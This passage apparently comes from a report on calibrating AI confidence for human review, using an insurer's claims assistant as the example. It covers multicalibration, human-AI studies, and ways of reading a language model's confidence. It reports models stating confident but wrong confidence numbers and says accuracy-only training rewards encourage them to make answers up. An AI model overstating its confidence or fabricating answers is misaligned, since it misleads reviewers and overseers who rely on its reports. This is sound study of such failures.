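If Rossellini and colleagues' cutoff calibration error is at most $\delta$, the average error within an interval of scores can still be as large as $\delta$ divided by the share of cases in that interval. To guarantee that the average score among the alarms is within 5 percentage points of the share that are real, the insurer would need a cutoff calibration error below about 0.0005 over all letters. Checking the alarms directly is far easier. Reviewers read them anyway, so a few weeks of their verdicts will show what share is real.

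The detection rate is harder to establish, because missed violations don't appear among the alarms. A random sample of 1,000 letters would contain one violation on average. Even if the insurer found all 10 violations in a week's letters and the monitor had flagged 9 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 55% to nearly 100%. Checking a promise of 90% detection requires a test set with hundreds of known violations, most of which the insurer would have to collect or write.

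## What a human reviewer needs the number to mean

When a deferral rule or a monitor sends a case to a human reviewer, the reviewer often knows something about it that the model doesn't. An adjuster may have spoken to the claimant, or may remember the garage that wrote the estimate. This knowledge is a good reason to have a reviewer, but it is also why a calibrated confidence may not give the reviewer what they need.

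Suppose the insurer has corrected the assistant's overconfidence, so that 60% of the recommendations it marks 60% are now right. There are 1,000 of these a week, each to pay or refuse a claim. Instead of fully reviewing each file, an adjuster skims it before seeing the number, and doubts 400 of the recommendations. Of those 400, 30% are right, compared with 80% of the other 600. The number is calibrated, since $0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.6$, but it is 30 points too high for the recommendations the adjuster doubts and 20 points too low for the rest.

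An adjuster who relies on the 60% figure accepts all 1,000 recommendations, because each seems more likely to be right than wrong, and makes 400 mistakes. Overruling the 400 doubted recommendations would cut the mistakes to 240 and, at 50 per mistake, save 8,000 a week. The adjuster can't learn this from the 60%, because it is an average over both groups.

### Multicalibration and alignment error

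Adjusters could learn to follow their doubts, and at 60% that would work. It may not work at other levels. Suppose the assistant also marks 1,000 recommendations 55%, and the adjuster doubts half of them because the photographs are blurred. The assistant has already allowed for the blur, so the doubt adds no information:

| Reported confidence | Adjuster's view | Recommendations | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
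| 60% | Doubts | 400 | 30% |
| 60% | Agrees | 600 | 80% |
| 55% | Doubts | 500 | 55% |
| 55% | Agrees | 500 | 55% |

The best policy is to overrule doubted recommendations at 60% confidence and accept them at 55%. An adjuster is unlikely to discover this, since it means trusting the assistant more when it is less confident.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that perfect calibration does not rule out such cases. They assume that a rational reviewer's policy is *monotone*: if the reviewer accepts a recommendation at given levels of their own confidence and the model's, they also accept it when both levels are at least as high. With some calibrated models, every monotone policy does worse than the best possible policy. This can happen even if the model's confidence is the true probability given all its inputs, because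 the reviewer's confidence also depends on information the model lacks. In the example, the best monotone policy overrules every doubted recommendation and makes 50 more mistakes a week than the best possible policy.

The size of the problem depends on how badly the order breaks down. Write $C$ for the model's confidence and $H$ for the reviewer's own confidence before seeing it. The *maximum alignment error* is

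$$\max_{h \le h',\; v \le v'} \big[\,P(\text{correct} \mid C = v, H = h) - P(\text{correct} \mid C = v', H = h')\,\big].$$

The alignment error is the largest drop in accuracy between two situations where both parties are at least as confident in the second as in the first. In the example, the largest drop is from the doubted claims at 55% to the doubted claims at 60%, so the error is $0.55 - 0.30 = 0.25$. If accuracy never drops this way, some monotone policy is optimal. Otherwise, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez bound the loss by a multiple of the alignment error. With the insurer's costs, the bound is 125 times the error, or about 31 per claim. The actual loss here is 1.25 per claim, so the bound is a poor guide to what a particular insurer would lose.

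Their remedy is *multicalibration*, which computer scientists introduced in 2018 as a fairness condition. It requires a model to be calibrated within each of several groups at once. Here the groups are the levels of the reviewer's confidence:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid C = v, H = h) = v \quad \text{for every } v \text{ and } h.$$

In the example, the assistant would have to show 30% on the 400 claims and 80% on the 600, and leave the 55% unchanged. An adjuster who then accepts everything above 50% follows the best policy without learning anything about the assistant. Multicalibration of this kind guarantees alignment, though only approximate alignment if the multicalibration is approximate.

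An analyst can achieve this by splitting the calibration set by the reviewer's confidence, sorting each part into equal-sized bins by the model's confidence, and replacing the model's number with the share of right answers in its bin. This takes far more data than ordinary calibration. With five bins of 100 labelled claims each, the insurer would need 500 claims at every level of adjuster confidence. If adjusters report the lowest level on only 5% of claims, the insurer would have to collect 10,000 claims to get 500 at that level.

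The adjusters also have to record their confidence before they see the assistant's, and the assistant's number for a claim can depend on whether the adjuster doubts it. An adjuster who doubts a claim, sees 30%, and lowers it further because of that doubt would be counting the doubt twice.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for signs of misalignment in 15,063 earlier predictions by 471 people, who had dated paintings, recognised cities, detected sarcasm and guessed incomes with an AI's help. People's confidence rose and fell with the AI's, regardless of what they had first thought, as the monotone assumption requires. The AI's advice improved their discrimination on all four tasks. But people with advice did better than the AI alone only at recognising cities, where the researchers found a single reversal. The four tasks differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

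### A test with playing cards

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested this more directly with a card game played by 703 participants. In each of 24 rounds, a computer drew one card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. The participant saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the drawn card's colour and gave a confidence that it was red. The participant then saw the AI's confidence and could revise both answers. A correct final guess won a point, worth £0.12, and a wrong one lost a point.

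The AI was calibrated by design, because for each confidence it could report there were two piles, one with more red cards than the number implied and one with fewer by the same margin. The researchers controlled alignment by choosing which cards participants saw. In one group, the selection favoured black cards when a pile had more red cards than the AI's number implied, and red cards when it had fewer. At any given AI confidence, these participants therefore tended to be less confident of red when red was more likely. A second group saw an unbiased selection, and a third saw one biased the opposite way, which exaggerated the difference between the pile and the AI's number.

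The fourth group saw cards selected in the same way as the first group's, but the AI's confidence was multicalibrated. The researchers fitted this correction on games played by 302 of the participants, using four levels of human confidence and five bins of AI confidence. The other 401 participants made up the four groups.

| Cards shown | AI confidence | Maximum alignment error | Measured calibration error |
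|---|---|---|---|
| Biased towards the AI's number | Original | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Unbiased | Original | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Biased away from the AI's number | Original | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Biased towards the AI's number | Multicalibrated | 0.12 | 0.033 |

Multicalibration cut the alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 and left the calibration error almost unchanged. Anyone who compared the three original displays by calibration error alone would have picked the one worst aligned with its users.

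The researchers counted how often participants ended with the best guess, the colour that made up most of the pile. Multicalibration raised this rate by about 0.02 whether or not a participant's first guess was already the best one. The odds in favour of a real improvement were more than 100 to 1 when it was, but only 2.59 to 1 when it was not.

The differences among the three groups with the original AI were much larger. When the first guess was wrong, participants in the two better-aligned groups recovered at a rate at least 0.15 higher than those in the misaligned group. The groups also saw different cards, which weakens this as evidence for alignment. If the visible cards lean towards the AI's number, a misled participant and the AI will often favour the same wrong colour, so the AI has fewer chances to correct the mistake. The researchers also calculated the best result a monotone policy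 could have achieved in each group and found barely any difference, so the loss described by their theorem explains little of the gap. Comparing the first and fourth groups is a cleaner test because only the displayed number differed, and the gain there was 0.02.

A card game lets researchers know the true probability in every round, control exactly what each party sees, and assign people to groups at random, which no insurer could do with real claims. But the participants' private information was a handful of cards that anyone can understand, and their confidence closely followed the share of red cards they saw. An adjuster's doubt may come from years of experience or from a bad mood, and two adjusters who both report 40% may mean different things by it. The experiment shows that a misaligned number can be corrected and that people benefit slightly, but not how large the benefit would be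 for experts, whose private information is richer but whose confidence may be a poorer guide to it.

### Experiments with uncalibrated displays

Some experiments cast doubt on whether reviewers need even ordinary calibration. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) gave people overconfident advice. They used 246 people's responses to model how people react to advice, then searched for the adjustment to the stated confidence that should make people's final answers most accurate. The resulting adjustment moved every number away from 50%. In the main experiment, 50 people on each of the four tasks mentioned above received either the original or the exaggerated numbers. Exaggeration improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. Among 100 British participants who did two of the tasks, final accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher with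 exaggerated advice (8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities).

Exaggeration helped because people made too little use of good advice. In the earlier data, they left their answers unchanged about half the time, even though on paintings the advice was right 90% of the time and their own answers only 64%. But an adjuster making full reviews errs on 2% of claims and the assistant on 18.5%, so an exaggerated number would push the adjuster towards the assistant's less accurate judgments. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and don't recommend it for practical use.

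*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether calibration itself affects people's trust and decisions. In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people approved or refused loans using a repayment forecast. Each person saw 20 cases from one of five versions of the forecasts. Recalibration cut the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, but it did not change how much people said they trusted the model or how closely their decisions followed its predictions.

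A further adjustment did change their decisions. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, holds that people treat a stated probability $p$ as if it were

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.71$, an estimate for Americans, people treat a stated 90% as about 79%. The researchers applied an approximate inverse of this function to the calibrated forecasts, which raised high numbers and lowered low ones. In both experiments, people's decisions then followed the predictions significantly more closely. But the study measured only how closely people followed the model, and following it more closely is an improvement only when people should follow it. An adjuster with their own information should sometimes depart from it.

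### Learning to correct a biased number

If reviewers can learn how far a confidence number is off, calibrating it beforehand matters less. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 people judged in 50 trials whether an AI's answer was right. They had only its stated confidence to go by, and found out after each trial whether they had judged correctly. The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence was roughly accurate for one group, too high for a second, too low for a third, and reversed for a fourth, so that high confidence meant the answer was probably wrong.

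| Stated confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people who saw biased numbers did as well as people who saw the standard ones. Reversed numbers were much harder to learn, and 44% of the people who saw them never did, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. This fits the assumption that reviewers expect higher confidence to mean more correct answers. It also suggests that misalignment is harder to learn to correct than ordinary overconfidence, because it creates reversals at only some combinations of confidence.

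The conditions favoured learning because the AI's confidence separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer would have judged 97% of them correctly, and people had no opinion of their own to weigh against it. An adjuster may wait months to find out that a refused claim was valid, or never find out, and cannot learn from the case without that feedback.

The reviewer's own confidence may also move toward the AI's. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people each predict whether other people earned more than $50,000 a year, first 40 times alone, then 40 times with an AI, then 40 times alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time with an average confidence of 80.4%, and the participants were right 64% of the time without help. While they worked with the AI, the gap between their average confidence and the AI's shrank by 0.42 standard deviations.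 Part of this change remained when they worked alone again. Immediate feedback on whether answers were right weakened the effect.

This made calibration worse for most participants. During the shared stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving towards its level took their confidence further from their accuracy. The correlation between a participant's confidence and accuracy was weak at the start (0.17) and fell to 0.06 with the AI and 0.03 afterwards. However, every participant saw the AI's confidence, so the study had no comparison group to show how much confidence would have changed through practice alone.

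If adjusters' confidence drifts in the same way, the multicalibration correction may become inaccurate. It depends on what an adjuster's "40% sure" meant when the insurer collected the calibration data, but after months of looking at the assistant's numbers, the same adjuster may say "60% sure" about the same kind of claim.

The drift can also be useful. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) reported an experiment in which 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in photographs were cancerous. They practised with the correct answers, then saw the predictions of an AI that was 94% accurate, and finally worked alone. A third saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another third saw recalibrated probabilities, mostly close to 0% or 100%, and the rest saw only "cancerous" or "not cancerous".

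Only the cautious, miscalibrated numbers improved people's later calibration. The group that saw them reduced its calibration error from 0.063 to 0.041, on a squared-error measure where zero is perfect, while the other two groups hardly changed. Participants had at first given far too many answers near 0% and 100%, although they were right only about 70% of the time. The cautious AI showed its group a level of confidence closer to what their own accuracy justified. They seem to have copied that general level without learning which cells were harder, since their ability to tell the two kinds of cell apart improved no more than the other groups' did.

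### Why the results conflict

Vodrahalli and colleagues got better results by overstating the AI's confidence, and *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* got them by understating it, but the two studies measured different things. The first scored the answers people gave while they could see the AI's advice. Overstatement improves those answers if the AI is more accurate and people underuse it. The second tested how well people judged their own accuracy once the AI was gone, which understatement improves if people are overconfident. Both conditions can hold for one reviewer, so exaggerated numbers might improve a new adjuster's decisions this week while making them a worse judge of their own reliability.

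Feedback probably explains some of the remaining differences. Vodrahalli and colleagues never told participants which answers were right, so nobody could discover that the numbers were inflated. Participants in Li and Steyvers did learn which answers were right, and most had learned to discount an inflated number within 50 trials. An insurer that inflates the assistant's confidence might therefore see a gain that fades as adjusters learn to discount it. This is a guess, because none of these experiments followed people over weeks, and all used volunteers recruited online instead of experts.

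The insurer still needs calibration, because a deferral rule with a threshold of 0.88 depends on an accurate number however adjusters use it, and an adjustment that suits a novice may not suit a veteran. The November study recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and disclosing any adjusted version shown for teaching. A contract can do the same by stating which number is promised to be calibrated and which is only for display. Researchers have also tried using conformal prediction to show reviewers a short list of possible answers instead of a percentage.

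### Combining answers and choosing who answers

Instead of showing adjusters a number and hoping they use it well, the insurer could have a program combine the two opinions. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, study what happens to calibration when it does. They assume that the person gives only an answer, since people's stated confidence is often unreliable. One method combines the two with Bayes' rule:

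$$P(y \mid h, f) = \frac{c_{y,h}\, f_y}{\sum_{y'} c_{y',h}\, f_{y'}},$$

where $f_y$ is the model's probability for outcome $y$ and $c_{y,h}$ is how often the person answers $h$ when the truth is $y$.

In the insurer's first example, the adjuster endorses 80% of the right recommendations and 30% of the wrong ones. For a recommendation marked 60%, an endorsement raises the probability to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.6}{0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4} = 0.8,$$

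and a doubt lowers it to 0.3. These are exactly the shares that were right in the two groups. The program needed only the adjuster's overall record.

The program loses the distinction between a firm opinion and a weak one. Suppose the adjuster endorsed half of those 600 recommendations after talking to the claimant and the other half after a glance, and that 95% of the first half and 65% of the second are right. The combined number is 80% for all of them. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that under fairly general conditions a combined prediction can stay calibrated within the groups of cases that the model distinguishes, but not within those that the person distinguishes. This also holds for the best possible program trained on both inputs. In a simulation of such a program, the calibration error was zero within the model's groups. Within the person's groups, it was 0.09 when the model and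 the person had overlapping information and 0.14 when their information was separate. Asking for several independent judgements on the same case or multicalibrating the model to the person would recover some of the lost information.

Bayes' rule, as used here, also assumes that the person and the model make their errors independently once the true answer is given. If the adjuster works from the same file as the assistant, and the assistant has already used all the relevant information in it, the correct probability stays at 60% whatever the adjuster answers. The formula still moves it to 80% or 30%, because it counts the same evidence twice. A better model can therefore make the combined prediction worse. Nalisnick and colleagues varied the calibration of an image classifier and combined its predictions with 28,997 classifications of everyday images by 145 people. The best-calibrated version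 never gave the best combined result. They also tested skin-lesion images with simulated human partners. When the partner used only the patient's age, sex and the lesion's location, which the classifier didn't have, the best-calibrated classifier did give the best result. Because the partners were simulated, this result supports the theory but is weak evidence about dermatologists.

Delegation avoids the problem of combining, because either the model or the person answers alone and each keeps whatever calibration it had. The difficulty is now in the component that chooses who answers, which has to compare the person's chance of error with the model's, as the insurer had to for the claim with the photograph and the claim with the missing document. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, if reviews cost nothing extra, a calibrated estimate of the person's accuracy gives the best decisions only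 if it is detailed enough to identify exactly the cases where the person is better. The more specialised the adjuster's knowledge, the more detail the estimate needs, until the component contains so much information about the adjuster's judgement that it could almost replace the adjuster.

Some of that detail may be unavailable to the system that assigns claims. Suppose the assistant gives 80% confidence to a group of recommendations, and 80% of them are right. Adjusters making quick checks decide 95% of these claims correctly if they have spoken to the claimant and 60% if they haven't, and they have spoken to half the claimants. If the system has no record of which half, it can use only the adjusters' average, 77.5%, which is lower than the assistant's 80%, so it leaves every claim to the assistant. Sending the adjusters just the claims on which they had spoken to the claimant would raise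 the share of right decisions from 80% to 87.5%. The system could gain those 7.5 points by checking the telephone log before assigning each claim.

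## Getting a confidence number from a language model

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, without needing a confidence number for the answer as a whole. To get the number that the insurer's assistant has so far supplied with every recommendation, engineers can ask the model for it, compute it from the probabilities of the tokens, sample several answers and measure how well they agree, or train a small classifier on the network's internal activity. These methods often give different results, and a company that rents its model through a commercial interface may be able to do little more than ask and sample.

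### Confidence stated in words

Asking a model to state its confidence works with any model that returns text, and it adds only a few tokens to the reply. In their multiple-choice tests, ffrench-Constant and colleagues ended each question by asking for the chosen option and a probability from 0 to 100. They treated a reply without a usable answer as a random choice made with 25% confidence, because leaving out such replies would have made models that refuse to answer hard questions look better than they are.

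The most common fault is that the numbers cluster near the top of the scale. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* sampled ten responses per question from three small open-weight models on a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 50%, and confidence clustered at high values for both right and wrong answers.

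A model's stated confidence is text like the rest of its reply, and the model can produce it without estimating how accurate the reply is. ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that such numbers may partly reflect how a model follows instructions or responds to the wording of the request.

### Token probabilities

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the assistant has to answer with the single word "pay" or "refuse", an engineer can read a confidence directly from the probabilities of those two words. For a longer answer, the probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which shrinks with length. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give a product of only 0.36. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, therefore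 use the average negative log-likelihood,

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{question and earlier tokens}),$$

which is about 0.05 for that answer and would be the same if it were twice as long. A lower value means a more predictable text.

The calculation needs no further run of the model, but it needs the token probabilities, which providers of commercial models often withhold. It also measures how predictable the wording is, which is different from how likely the answer is to be right. Suppose the assistant would write "refuse the claim" with probability 0.5, "decline the claim" with 0.3 and "pay the claim" with 0.2. It recommends refusal with a total probability of 0.8, but its most likely wording has a probability of only 0.5. The number can also be too high when a model reasons at length before it answers, because the final word can have a probability close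 to 1 once the reasoning has named it.

### Agreement across repeated samples

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can produce different answers. If the assistant considers a claim ten times and recommends refusing it seven times, the agreement is 70%. Researchers call this use of repeated answers *self-consistency*.

*Semantic entropy* extends the idea to answers in free text. A program samples several answers, checks which of them imply each other, and groups those with the same meaning. If a share $s_j$ of the answers falls into group $j$, the entropy is

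$$H = -\sum_j s_j \ln s_j.$$

Seven answers of "refuse" and three of "pay" give an entropy of 0.61, while ten answers with the same meaning give zero. "Refuse" and "decline" now count as one answer, so differences in wording no longer raise the entropy. The method needs only the model's text, so it suits commercial models, but it takes a lot of computation. With ten samples per claim, the insurer's 10,000 claims a week would need 100,000 answers, plus the comparisons between them.

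Asking a model the same question repeatedly can't reveal a mistake that it makes every time. Phillips and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short questions about trivia and medicine. On a large share of the trivia questions, one of them, Qwen3-4B, had a semantic entropy of almost zero, meaning that its repeated answers nearly all had the same meaning. These included both correct and invented answers.

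A deferral rule based on entropy can't separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same score, which puts a floor under its error rate. Suppose the assistant's repeated answers agree perfectly on each of 6,000 claims a week, and 10% of those answers are wrong. All 6,000 claims have the same entropy, so no threshold can bring the error rate in that group below 10%. Phillips and colleagues saw such a floor with another model, Ministral 8B, on biomedical questions, where entropy-based rules could not get the error rate below 15% without deferring almost every question. When they set a threshold to meet a stricter target on held-out data, the error rate on new questions was well above the target.

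### Probes on hidden states

As a network processes a question, each of its layers represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, the *hidden state*. A *probe* is a simple statistical model, usually linear, that predicts something from these numbers. To build a probe for correctness, engineers run the model on questions with known answers, record the hidden state at the end of each question, mark whether the model then answered correctly, and fit a logistic regression. Scoring a new question then takes almost no extra computation, and the score is available before the model has written a word. But the insurer would need access to the model's internals, which in practice means using an open-weight model. It would also be better to fit the probe on several thousand labelled claims than on several hundred.

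Phillips and colleagues compared a probe of this kind with semantic entropy on the trivia questions:

| Model | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

Neither method is better for every model, so the insurer would have to test both on its own model. The two scores were only moderately correlated, and the probe gave different scores to many Qwen answers that all had zero entropy. A second logistic regression that combined the two scores generally separated right from wrong answers better than entropy alone and kept error rates closer to their targets. The clearest exception was with semantic entropy on the hardest medical questions. Phillips and colleagues suggest a probe is harder to calibrate when the model is rarely right. They tested only small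 models and short answers, so it is unclear how far the results apply to large models that write long reports.

#### Stated confidence and the internal signal

Probes can also help explain why stated confidence is unreliable. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied three families of open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how often a model got each question right over 50 attempts and fitted one probe to predict this rate from the hidden state. They fitted a second probe to predict the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence on new questions.

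Each linear probe defines a direction in the space of hidden states. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine between the accuracy and confidence probes' directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has usable information about its accuracy but doesn't use it when stating a confidence.

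Orthogonality alone is weak evidence for this conclusion, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly orthogonal. An intervention gives better evidence that stated confidence has its own direction. Miao and Ungar computed the average difference between hidden states that led to high stated confidence and those that led to low, then added or subtracted a multiple of it while the model was writing. On the same mathematics problems, this moved Mistral-7B's average stated confidence from 65% up to 99% or down to 23%.

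The relationship between the confidence and accuracy signals also depended on what the model was asked to do. Miao and Ungar took the difference between the average hidden states for high and low confidence, and did the same for high and low accuracy. When the model only rated its chances, the cosine between these two differences reached +0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. A simple precaution would be to ask for the confidence in a separate request. But a rating given before the model solves the problem estimates its chance of getting that question right, so it can't reflect a mistake in the particular answer the model later gives.

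Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to decide how far to shift the stated confidence, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. An overseer who can read the hidden states could use the probe's number directly, so the method is more useful when people will read the confidence in the model's reply.

### Comparing the sources

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) compared several signals on one task, in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, had to decide whether to solve each mathematics problem or hand it to a stronger system. The right decision was to solve the problem if at least one of five attempts succeeded.

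| Signal | Answers needed first | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained methods that use only the question | 0 | at most 0.57 |
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 1 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.75 |
| Self-consistency | 5 | 0.78 |
| Model trained to assess itself | 0 | 0.80 |

Sampling five answers worked little or no better than reading the token probabilities of one. The trained model did best and used only about 151 tokens per problem, because it decided without writing a solution. In separate runs on the same model, a probe on the question scored 0.71 and the trained model scored 0.85. However, training changes the model whose ability is being estimated.

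### What a model does with a confidence signal

If an agent decides for itself when to ask for help, a good confidence signal is of little use unless it influences that decision in the right cases. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" at the end of a model's reasoning about a question, then let the model continue until it answered or called a tool for help. Everything before the inserted sentence was identical, so any difference in behaviour came from that sentence.

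Across nine open-weight models and two question-answering tasks, expressing doubt instead of confidence raised the rate of delegation by a median of 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models served by their providers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the increase was 53 to 70 points. A change of decision counted as appropriate if the model delegated a problem it had failed without help or answered one it had solved. A median of 42% of the changes were appropriate, and the median gain over changing decisions at random was only 2 points.

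The inserted sentences carried no information about any particular problem, because every problem received the same two. A model that could judge its own ability could have followed the sentence expressing doubt on problems it was likely to fail and ignored it on the others. These models mostly followed whichever sentence they received. An accurate probe could therefore probably steer an agent's delegation through such sentences, but an inaccurate one would steer it just as strongly. This is another reason to have a program outside the model compare the confidence with the threshold.

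### Frontier models in 2026

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a September audit of question-answering AI agents, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. In a version of the test with buried evidence, 118 of its 123 answers with a usable confidence number fell between 90% and 100%. A rule that deferred answers below 90% would have accepted all 118, of which 19% were wrong, and deferred the other five, of which four were wrong. The model's low numbers were therefore informative, but rare. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely. It was close to calibrated in the standard version and mildly overconfident with buried evidence.

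The gap was far wider on research mathematics. On 12 August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and stated a probability for each. It had worked on all of them by 1 September. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, removed 13 that had already been solved or had defective statements. The model's stated probabilities implied that it would settle about 54 of the remaining 87, but it settled 9, with computer-checked proofs.

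| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The expected calibration error was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from always reporting 50%. The order of the probabilities was still informative, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures rated 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use the ratings to choose which problems to try first, though with only nine successes the size of the advantage is uncertain.

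Khaitan and colleagues point out that the model chose the problems, so nothing is known about its ratings below 50%. The gap is still a calibration failure, because a calibrated forecaster's 60% should also hold for problems it selects. They found that the model often mistook a plausible reduction of a problem for a full proof. This error may be more common in research than in routine work, so the insurer shouldn't expect a fifty-point gap on motor claims.

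Benchmarks of factual knowledge usually test self-assessment less directly, by letting models decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its index runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise it, wrong answers lower it by the same amount, and declining has no effect. According to *Behold Mythos!*, when Claude Fable 5 was released in June 2026, it ranked first on the index and on accuracy, but 15th on a measure of how often a model declines instead of answering wrongly.

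These rankings are compatible. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A model with excellent self-knowledge would therefore still give many wrong answers on this test. An insurer with a threshold of 0.88 needs a different policy, and the index doesn't show how well a model would follow it. The hallucination rate is also inadequate on its own. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%, on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a leaderboard that changes as new models appear. A model can reach such a rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer, however few it can answer correctly.

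Anthropic describes a similar trade-off in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. On factual questions without access to sources, the model declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower, which suggests the extra answers were right at most about half the time.

Progress is clearer among models that judge other models' output, as monitors do. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared older and newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models on judging whether a text is faithful to its source. Verdicts from the newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were more consistent with the models' stated confidence. This consistency is useful, but a consistent judge can still be overconfident.

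A model's settings also affect its score. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' tests, published in July 2026, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with the standard setting and 0.121 with high effort. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, close to the best models' 0.103. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the models in all these tests. Anyone testing the newer models should use the reasoning effort planned for actual use.

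### Rewards that train confidence

Some of this overconfidence comes from training. Late in training, developers commonly use reinforcement learning, in which a checker scores the model's answers and high-scoring answers are made more likely. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2026 that rewarding accuracy alone encourages models to make things up for this reason. Such a reward also doesn't depend on any confidence the model states, so training does nothing to make that number accurate.

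Kalai and colleagues propose a quiz in which a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ for some threshold $t$. With a chance $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. To match the insurer's threshold of 0.88, a wrong answer would have to cost about 7.3. A model trained this way would abstain at the right point for this insurer, but not for a company with different costs.

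Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train the confidence itself. The model gives an answer and a confidence $c$, and its reward is

$$R = y - (c-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards accuracy and the second is the Brier penalty. A right answer at 80% confidence earns 0.96, and a wrong one at 80% earns −0.64.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show that the two approaches belong to one family. Suppose the model takes part in Kalai and colleagues' quiz at every threshold $t$ below its stated confidence $c$ and abstains at every threshold above it. If the quiz at threshold $t$ has weight $2(1-t)$, the total reward for a right answer is

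$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2,$$

and for a wrong one it is

$$-\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -c^2.$$

These are exactly the rewards in Damani and colleagues' formula. Stating 80% therefore amounts to accepting every quiz with a threshold up to 80%, and overstating confidence means accepting quizzes that have an expected loss.

### When a deliberate mistake pays

A developer who cares most about calibration might want to give the Brier penalty more weight. Let the reward be $y - k(c-y)^2$. For a model with a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

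$$p - k\,p(1-p) - k(c-p)^2.$$

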